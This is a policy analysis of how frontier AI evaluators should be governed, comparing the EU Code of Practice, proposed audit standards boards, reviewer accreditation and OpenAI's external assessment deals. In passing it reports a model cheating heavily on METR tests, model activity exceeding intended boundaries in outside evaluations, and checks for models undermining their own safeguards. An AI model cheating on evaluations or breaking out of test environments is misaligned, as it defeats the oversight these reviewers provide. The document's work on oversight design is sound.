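The text changed a good deal during drafting. The first draft was an outline with many open questions. The third had 16 safety and security commitments, which the chairs reduced to 10 in the final version. They also narrowed the list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess, dropping large-scale illegal discrimination between the second and third drafts. The final list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

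### What the Code says about outside evaluators

The first draft called for independent expert assessment in fairly general terms. The final safety chapter requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. This saves reviewers from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, and if it has overlooked a new ability, it will think its model is safer than it is. The second exception applies when the developer has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are only a few dozen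 evaluation organisations in the world, so a developer could fail to find a qualified one without having tried to avoid review.

The Code also expects developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It covers outside testing more fully than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but neither document sets an acceptable level of risk. Each developer defines its own levels of risk, explains why it considers them appropriate and decides whether its model stays within them. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning.

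### Who signed and who objected

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included 26 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

Some companies that signed had reservations too. Google worried that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe. Shortly before the Code came out, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years.

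Civil society groups complained that the developers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected that model providers had been invited to special workshops with the chairs, while other participants had fewer chances to make their case. Reporters Without Borders left the process in early 2025 because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable information.

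The developers' expertise justifies the workshops for questions of method, but much less for deciding which risks belonged on the compulsory list.

### How the Code works now

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with support from a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and must show that it complies in another way. Signing the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide.

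Some of the Code's wording still needs explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code divides that responsibility into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study interprets these roles from the Code's wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and offers companies a checklist. A standards committee might have argued about the definitions before publication, but the Code's drafters published a usable text first and left some of that work for later.

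### What the Appia Foundation wants to add

Even a finished standard can be too general for a reviewer to apply. If it requires a firm to manage risk "appropriately", for example, an auditor still has to work out what evidence to ask for. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn existing standards into criteria that assessors can check. Appia's 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard.

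Appia plans two sets of free public specifications. One will explain what the requirements mean for a particular model, system or process, and the other will help assessors test whether it meets them. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's software, and the employer's own staff configure it. Under Appia's scheme, each would prove only what it is responsible for and pass the evidence to the next. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI hopes this will give outside reviewers clearer evidence they can reuse.

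This could save small companies a lot of money, since they can't examine a large developer's model themselves. But the evidence may no longer be accurate once a second company changes the model. For example, retraining the model on that company's own data may remove some of the safeguards that the first company tested. Appia would need to specify which changes require a new test, and a company that has just paid for an assessment will want as few of them as possible.

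Clubic also points out that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow. Some would also earn money from the results, because Nemko and Naaia work in AI assessment and compliance, and Armilla AI insures AI systems. Appia plans an advisory council with members from universities, governments and civil society, but advisers can be outvoted or ignored. Where the underlying standard sets no limit on risk, Appia's members could choose one in what looks like a technical document.

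### How the routes compare

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | JTC 21 standards | Code of Practice (safety chapter) | Appia specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About three years is typical for an ISO/IEC standard | Nearly three years and five months until the first took legal effect; several due in 2027 | Just over nine months | Launched in June 2026 |
| Technical detail | Management processes, without tests or pass marks | Should include test methods and verifiable criteria; the first covers management | Duties on testing, security and outside access; developers choose most methods | Detailed assessment criteria planned |
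| Legal effect | None by itself | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance, without the presumption | None by itself |
| Who held the pen | Experts from national standards bodies | Experts from national standards bodies, with Commission observers | 13 appointed experts | Mainly the member companies |

The Code was written much faster than JTC 21's standards, partly because its scope was smaller. The Code is one text of broad commitments, while JTC 21 has to cover ten areas in enough detail for a company to rely on in a legal dispute. Procedure also explains some of the difference, because 13 people who can overrule an objection will finish sooner than hundreds who have to resolve it.

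Formal standards bodies are best suited to matters that change slowly, such as what records a developer keeps, how a reviewer reports its findings and what makes a testing laboratory competent. The Commission has asked JTC 21 to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what specialists already accept as good practice. Engineers largely agree on how to keep a reliable log, but not yet on how to score a model that cheats. A committee that tried to settle scoring now would probably standardise a method that soon stopped working.

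For unsettled questions such as test methods, an expert-drafted code is the better choice, provided its drafters revise it often. The AI Act treats the Code as a temporary substitute for a harmonised standard. Replacing the Code with a standard makes sense for the parts that have settled, but it could do harm for test methods. Once a standard offers the presumption of conformity, companies have a strong reason to follow it even after a newer version of the Code contains a better test.

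## What would an independent audit standards board add?

The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice finished their main job when the final text came out. A standing board would keep such experts in post to replace tests that stop working. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue for such a board in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. The United States has had one for company audits since 2002. It seems to have improved audits, but it has often been slow and depends heavily on the officials who appoint its members.

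### Why fixed audit standards fail for AI

Manheim and colleagues distinguish AI standards, which set requirements for developers, from audit standards, which describe how auditors should do their checks. They expect a fixed audit standard to go out of date quickly because the products being audited keep changing. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read images and then to make them.

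Other people's inventions can also change the risk a model poses. Auditors had no reason to test early text-only models for the ability to carry out long plans. In 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model so they could pursue a plan in steps. An audit from the month before would have missed this ability, even though the model itself had not changed.

Publishing a fixed test can spoil it too, because the questions may end up in a model's training data. If a standard sets a numerical limit, developers who find safety expensive will tend to do only enough to stay within it.

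All this shows that someone has to keep revising the tests, but a government agency or the Code's drafters could also do that. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead recommends informal audits without hard standards, because companies can game such standards. Informal audits are good at exposing problems nobody thought to look for, but a regulator that has to treat two developers equally needs results it can compare.

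### What the board would do

The board would issue guidance as new problems arose, and would rely on broad principles backed by rules that it could easily change. For example, METR's usual scoring rule failed when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated very often. A principle that auditors must report the result under every reasonable treatment of cheating would still have worked, although a regulator would have had to decide which result mattered.

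Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine a company's management, its safety culture and its models during training. Auditors would report a serious fault even if the developer had fixed it before release, because the fault is evidence of how the company works. This is a good rule for a formal audit, but it could discourage developers from asking reviewers for help early on, so a board would need to keep informal advice separate from audits.

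The proposal is less clear about what happens after a bad result. In one passage, the audit only establishes facts, and lawmakers decide what to require. In another, standard setters define tests that a model must pass before development or release can continue. The second version would let the board decide which results are acceptable, and the board would need a much stronger democratic mandate.

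Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI to take part, but they don't allocate board seats. They leave the board's structure and funding to a coalition of companies, auditors, governments and international agencies. This is a large gap because the companies would help design the board meant to check them.

### Accounting rules and auditing rules

Writers on AI audits often confuse the bodies that set accounting standards with those that set auditing standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private US body, writes the rules companies use to prepare their accounts, such as when a sale counts as revenue. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules auditors use to check those accounts, such as how much evidence they need. Manheim and colleagues credit FASB with making auditors report misstatements, which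 is an auditing standard setter's job. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes a similar mistake about the international standard setters.

The difference matters because an auditor can correctly verify a misleading number. Until 2019, US companies could leave many long-term leases off their balance sheets. When FASB changed the rule, companies had to add billions of dollars of obligations from leases they had already signed. Better auditing could not have put those obligations on the balance sheets, because the old accounts had followed the rules.

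| Question | Financial reporting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company report? | FASB's accounting rules | Rules on what counts as a safety incident |
| How must the auditor check it? | PCAOB's auditing standards | Rules on which logs to inspect and how many |
| Is the result good enough? | Investors and lenders decide for themselves | Someone has to set an acceptance level |

Suppose a developer reports three incidents in a year because it counts only the times a model escaped from its test environment. If it also counted failed attempts, it would report 40. An auditor could confirm either figure, so an AI board that wrote only auditing rules would let the developer choose the lower one.

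Finance also has no close equivalent of an acceptance level for most companies. A firm can lose a lot of money and still get a clean audit opinion, as long as its accounts show the loss. Investors who dislike the result can sell their shares, but people exposed to a dangerous model have no similar way to avoid the risk. So even an exact copy of the PCAOB would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

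### How Congress replaced self-regulation

Before 2002, the accountants' professional association wrote the US auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed one another. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its accounts left out. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its quality controls had passed a review by a rival firm, Deloitte.

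Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation outside the government. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may audit a listed company without registering with the PCAOB.

**Appointments.** The SEC appoints the board's five full-time members to staggered five-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. Exactly two members must be or have been certified accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years before the appointment. Members can't hold another job or share in an audit firm's profits. Unlike on a board of stakeholders, neither audit firms nor investors have a seat of their own.

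Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy. Under the U.S. Code, companies pay in proportion to their market value. The SEC (2026) approved a levy of $280.3 million on companies for 2026, so a company with 1% of their total market value would pay about $2.8 million. It can't reduce that amount by choosing a more lenient auditor. Fines go towards scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB doesn't profit from punishing audit firms.

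The PCAOB drafts a standard and invites comments, but the SEC must approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also amend the PCAOB's rules, much as it can with FINRA's.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Inspectors examine how a firm trains and pays its staff, and they review some of its audits in detail. At each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), they review 50 to 60 audits a year and pick those that look risky, according to Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*. If inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls and the firm corrects the weakness within 12 months, the PCAOB keeps the criticism secret. Manheim and colleagues would want it published.

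**Sanctions.** The PCAOB can fine auditors, suspend them or revoke a firm's registration. The SEC can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

### How fast the PCAOB changes its rules

A permanent board can still be slow. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards on an "interim" basis, and it did not replace some of the most basic ones until 2024. In December 2019 it first consulted the public on QC 1000, a new standard for audit firms' quality controls. It later postponed the standard by a year, to 15 December 2026, and its new chair ordered another consultation on parts of it, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

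A smaller change shows how a board can make a rule last longer. One PCAOB standard restricts the assurance auditors can give when a company sells securities more than 135 days after its last audited or reviewed accounts. The limit works reasonably well while companies report every quarter, but the SEC has proposed letting them report twice a year. In November 2026 the PCAOB proposed replacing the 135 days with the company's next filing deadline, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026). The limit would then change with the reporting schedule. Even this small change needs two months of public comment, a final decision and the SEC's approval.

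### Whether audits got better

The best evidence on whether PCAOB inspections improve audits comes from countries that blocked them. Some governments, including China's, kept inspectors out for years, even though auditors there worked for companies listed in the United States. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries differed in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if inspections improve audits.

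The PCAOB's figures are harder to interpret because its inspectors choose risky audits, so the results don't describe the average audit. Inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the Big Four fell from 26% to 20%. A rise in these rates could mean worse audits or stricter inspectors. More than 20 years after the PCAOB's creation, one of its members, George Botic, was still asking whether it should adopt a formal definition of audit quality.

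Inspection also gave audit firms a new reason to cheat. KPMG hired a former PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which audits the inspectors would review, and later received more from someone still working there. Its staff used the information to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on training exams. An AI board would face the same danger with its unpublished tests, because a developer about to release a model would benefit greatly from seeing them.

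### What politics did to the PCAOB

Under the original law, the SEC could remove a member only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it left the president with too little control, so the SEC can now remove members at will. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017 and 2018 and removed the chair in 2021. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) notes that an overhaul after a change of administration is not new.

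In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and give its work to the SEC, but the provision broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July of that year. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52%. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the board.

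The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY and retired in 2019, so he meets the five-year rule. CPA Practice Advisor's *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB* notes that former EY partners now hold three of the top posts in American financial reporting, including the chairs of the PCAOB and FASB. *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, a commentary from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, predicts looser enforcement and fewer new standards. The previous board had imposed record fines, and many audit firms objected to them.

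The PCAOB still works, however. In September 2026 a federal court ruled in its favour against two auditors facing discipline (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November it created five enforcement units, and *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history. But the SEC is building its own group to pursue auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Losing that office would matter because investors have no seats on the board.

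### What AVERI can do without legal power

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is the organisation most closely associated with the idea of a PCAOB for AI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a nonprofit think tank that tries to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It promotes the AI Assurance Levels and argues for auditing whole companies as well as individual models.

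AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its donors include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some employees of AI companies. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI takes no money from developers but accepts free use of their models. Refusing developers' money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though Fathom campaigns for independent verification and the AI Underwriting Company, as an insurer, would benefit from better audits.

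No law requires developers to follow AVERI's advice or auditors to register with it, so it can't fine anyone or withdraw an auditor's permission to work. Insurers and large customers could put some pressure on developers to follow its advice by refusing to deal with those that lack an audit, but a developer with enough other customers could still refuse to be audited.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate oversight institution that would accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Frontier AI has so few developers that it could examine every major audit, whereas the PCAOB can examine only a sample.

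### A possible charter

An American AI board could copy the PCAOB's best features and fix some of its weaknesses. Here is one way to do it, with illustrative numbers.

| Clause | Rule | Mainly protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board writes test methods, reporting definitions and reviewer rules; the legislature sets acceptance levels | Experts or companies choosing the public's risk | A scoring method can still decide who passes |
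| Seats | Seven full-time members: two former developers, two testing specialists, one safety engineer from another industry and two people chosen to represent the public; no outside income | Companies | Former developers may share the industry's assumptions |
| Terms | One seven-year term each, with one ending every year | Politicians | Technical knowledge goes out of date |
| Funding | A compulsory levy on developers, based on AI revenue and fixed for five years, with a year's spending in reserve | Companies and politicians | A few companies pay nearly everything |
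| Rule approval | A rule takes effect after 30 days unless the supervising agency objects in writing | Politicians who stall | The agency can object to everything |
| Powers | Register reviewers, repeat their audits, fine them and revoke their registration | Lenient reviewers | The board can't order a developer to repair a model |
| Removal | Only for misconduct or incapacity, after a public hearing | Politicians | US courts may strike it down |

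The levy would do most to protect the board from companies, because a developer couldn't withdraw its money after an unwelcome decision. But thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's levy, while perhaps a dozen developers would pay this one. If one of them earned 40% of the industry's revenue, it would pay $24 million of a $60 million budget. If that developer collapsed or left, the reserve could cover the shortfall for a while.

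The fixed funding period may protect the board from politicians better than the removal clause, since the Supreme Court struck down the PCAOB's removal clause. The SEC could not have cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget under a five-year settlement. Longer terms would also help. One PCAOB term ends each year, so a new administration can fill three of the five seats within three years without removing anyone. With seven seats and seven-year terms staggered the same way, it would need four years to fill a majority.

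A purely private board could write its own rules for removing members and avoid much of the constitutional problem, but like AVERI it could not compel anyone. A board with legal force needs the backing of the government, which can also appoint sympathetic members, block new rules or persuade the legislature to abolish the board.

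## Who should approve, choose and pay the reviewers?

Even a well-designed audit board would depend on the reviewers who apply its standards. AI developers currently choose their own reviewers, and no outside body formally confirms that those reviewers are competent. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. Besides paying their reviewers, AI developers control the access to secret models that reviewers need, which gives them further influence.

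### How accreditation works

Accreditation is a chain of checks. An accreditor examines a reviewer's competence and impartiality, and the reviewer examines the developer. The accreditor never judges the AI model itself. If a laboratory wanted accreditation to test models for biological risks, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The laboratory names the tests it wants to be accredited for. These form its "scope".
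2. The accreditor reads the laboratory's procedures, staff records and rules on conflicts of interest.
3. Assessors who know the field visit the laboratory and watch its staff run a test.
4. The laboratory corrects any faults, and people who did not carry out the assessment decide whether to accredit it.
5. The accreditor returns at least every two years, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

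Somebody also has to check the accreditors. In most countries they inspect one another under international agreements. EU law also gives each member state a single national accreditor, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other states. This guards against the danger, described in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024), that organisations that train and certify AI auditors may compete by making their certificates quicker and cheaper to get. Governments should therefore set a minimum level of competence.

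### What the ISO standards leave out

Three international standards would cover much of this chain.

| Standard | Who follows it | Main requirements | Gap for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Impartial decisions, competent assessors, regular reassessment | Few people know enough about frontier models to assess a reviewer |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Trained staff, validated methods, estimates of uncertainty, clear reports | Many AI tests have no validated method |
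| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who understand AI, enough audit time, impartiality | It covers audits of management systems, not tests of dangerous abilities |

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is the closest match to what a model tester does. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can check its method on a sample with a known amount of lead, but no one has a reference model whose level of danger is known. An accreditor could therefore confirm that a model tester follows its procedure, but not that the procedure predicts real harm.

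None of the three standards gives a reviewer the right to see a developer's models, and all of them allow the client to choose and pay the reviewer. They also don't cover how to keep a model from breaking out of a test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in evaluations at two outside testing partners. An accreditor of AI reviewers would need to inspect their security as closely as their scientific work.

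An approved reviewer can also examine the wrong thing. The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, an officially recognized certifier, had approved PIP's quality system for years. Its inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

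### California's registry and proposed licences

California's register of AI auditors, under AB 1405, should open in 2027. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering, according to Mondaq. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of a model's hacking skills for some other purpose might not be covered.

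Applicants list their certifications, describe their services and submit a standard procedure. This is a lower bar than accreditation, where someone watches the applicant work. The independence rules are stricter. Auditors may not:

- take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

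An engineer who leaves OpenAI's biology team in March 2029 would have to wait until March 2030 to audit that team's work, but could audit Google's immediately. That seems a fair compromise in a field with so few specialists. The ban on financial interests can hardly cover the audit fee, because then almost no one could audit for a living. So a registered auditor may still depend on the client for its next contract.

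The state's November report goes further, recommending licences for IVOs that the state could revoke if a reviewer lost its independence or expertise. It suggests only that the state consider having officials match reviewers with companies, CalMatters reported.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund a public computing cloud. The cloud may be worth having, but the surcharge would add more to the price of a long review than a short one, and companies that choose their own reviewers already have reason to prefer short reviews.

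California could influence reviewers well beyond the state. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian.

### What OpenAI agreed with four reviewers

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work with its internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on Apollo's part.

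| Reviewer | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour |

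Goodfire's job is closer to consulting than to auditing. It will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Under a rule like California's, Goodfire could not later audit a model it had helped repair.

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements provide less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams in many cases, and can withhold information from Apollo because of technical obstacles, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

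Limited access to staff is a particular problem for reviewers. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that interviews help reviewers find their own blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

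OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the delay has a fixed end. Apollo also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine.

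In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements as useful, voluntary work with credible partners, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. His conclusion seems right. Whenever the company under review writes the terms, it can offer less than it promised, and the reviewer can only accept or walk away.

### Why refusing payment is not enough

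METR is funded by donations instead of fees from AI companies, but it still needs resources that only those companies can provide. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

The investigators had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More money would have paid for more investigators, but OpenAI decided how long the team could stay.

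METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026 and marks five of them as partnerships with the developer. The other covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because their weights are open. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. According to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in.

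More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The letter also suggests that companies admit several evaluation groups and give all of them the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

OpenAI has let in several groups of outside reviewers, but on terms that vary by group and with less access than its staff have. Giving all reviewers the same access would help readers compare the results and make it harder for a company to reward a friendly reviewer with better access.

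### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

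OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In an open letter, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts.

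Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, and the November agreement shows that it did not. But reviewers learn a great deal from employees who volunteer information, and after this dispute employees may well say less.

A written rule could help both sides by listing what staff may tell an approved reviewer and forbidding the company from punishing staff who keep to the list. California's report proposes extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, but a whistleblower law is better suited to reports of serious wrongdoing than to ordinary conversations with an auditor.

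### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, the factory hires and pays the auditor. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board, which can punish factories and remove dishonest auditors from its approved list.

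The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the Board to test an alternative. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
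3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of sites and repeated the measurements. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as compliant.

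The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which would lower the rate to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client, so better auditors joining the new system can't alone explain the gap.

Factories with honest audits also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across pollutants. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose once the Board knew what they were emitting.

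The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the result doesn't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements or the higher fee. The evidence is still unusually strong because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its normal rules in 2015.

### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

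Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P could expect larger fees or where the borrower was weaker, which is the pattern a conflict of interest would produce.

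The damage became obvious in the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry. Payment by issuers was only one cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC has never adopted such a system. Borrowers still choose and pay their agencies. Legislators who want AI reviewers to be assigned should probably require it before a profitable market develops in which companies choose their own.

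### What carries over to frontier AI

Random assignment can work with as few as two reviewers. It worked in Gujarat mainly because auditors could no longer win or lose clients through their verdicts. If only two teams could test frontier models for biological risks, a developer would know that it would get one or the other, but neither team could earn more work by pleasing it. Conflicts of interest may often rule out one of the two, however, and random assignment is impossible with only one competent team.

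AI tests are easier to repeat than smoke measurements in one respect. Smoke disperses, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. That team needs the same tools and access as the first, however, and each additional team with access to secret models increases the risk of a leak. A secure site run by the board or the state could reduce that risk.

Because there are few reviews, the board should also repeat key tests from nearly every major one. An auditor in Gujarat took readings of several pollutants at several factories, so random checks would soon reveal a habit of lying. But if an AI reviewer softened one report a year and the board repeated a random fifth of all reviews, the board would have an 80% chance of missing the soft report that year and about a 51% chance of missing all three over three years.

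That would not be very expensive. If twelve developers each had two $1 million reviews a year, the pool would need $24 million a year. Repeating the most important tests from every review, at an assumed $100,000 per review, would add $2.4 million.

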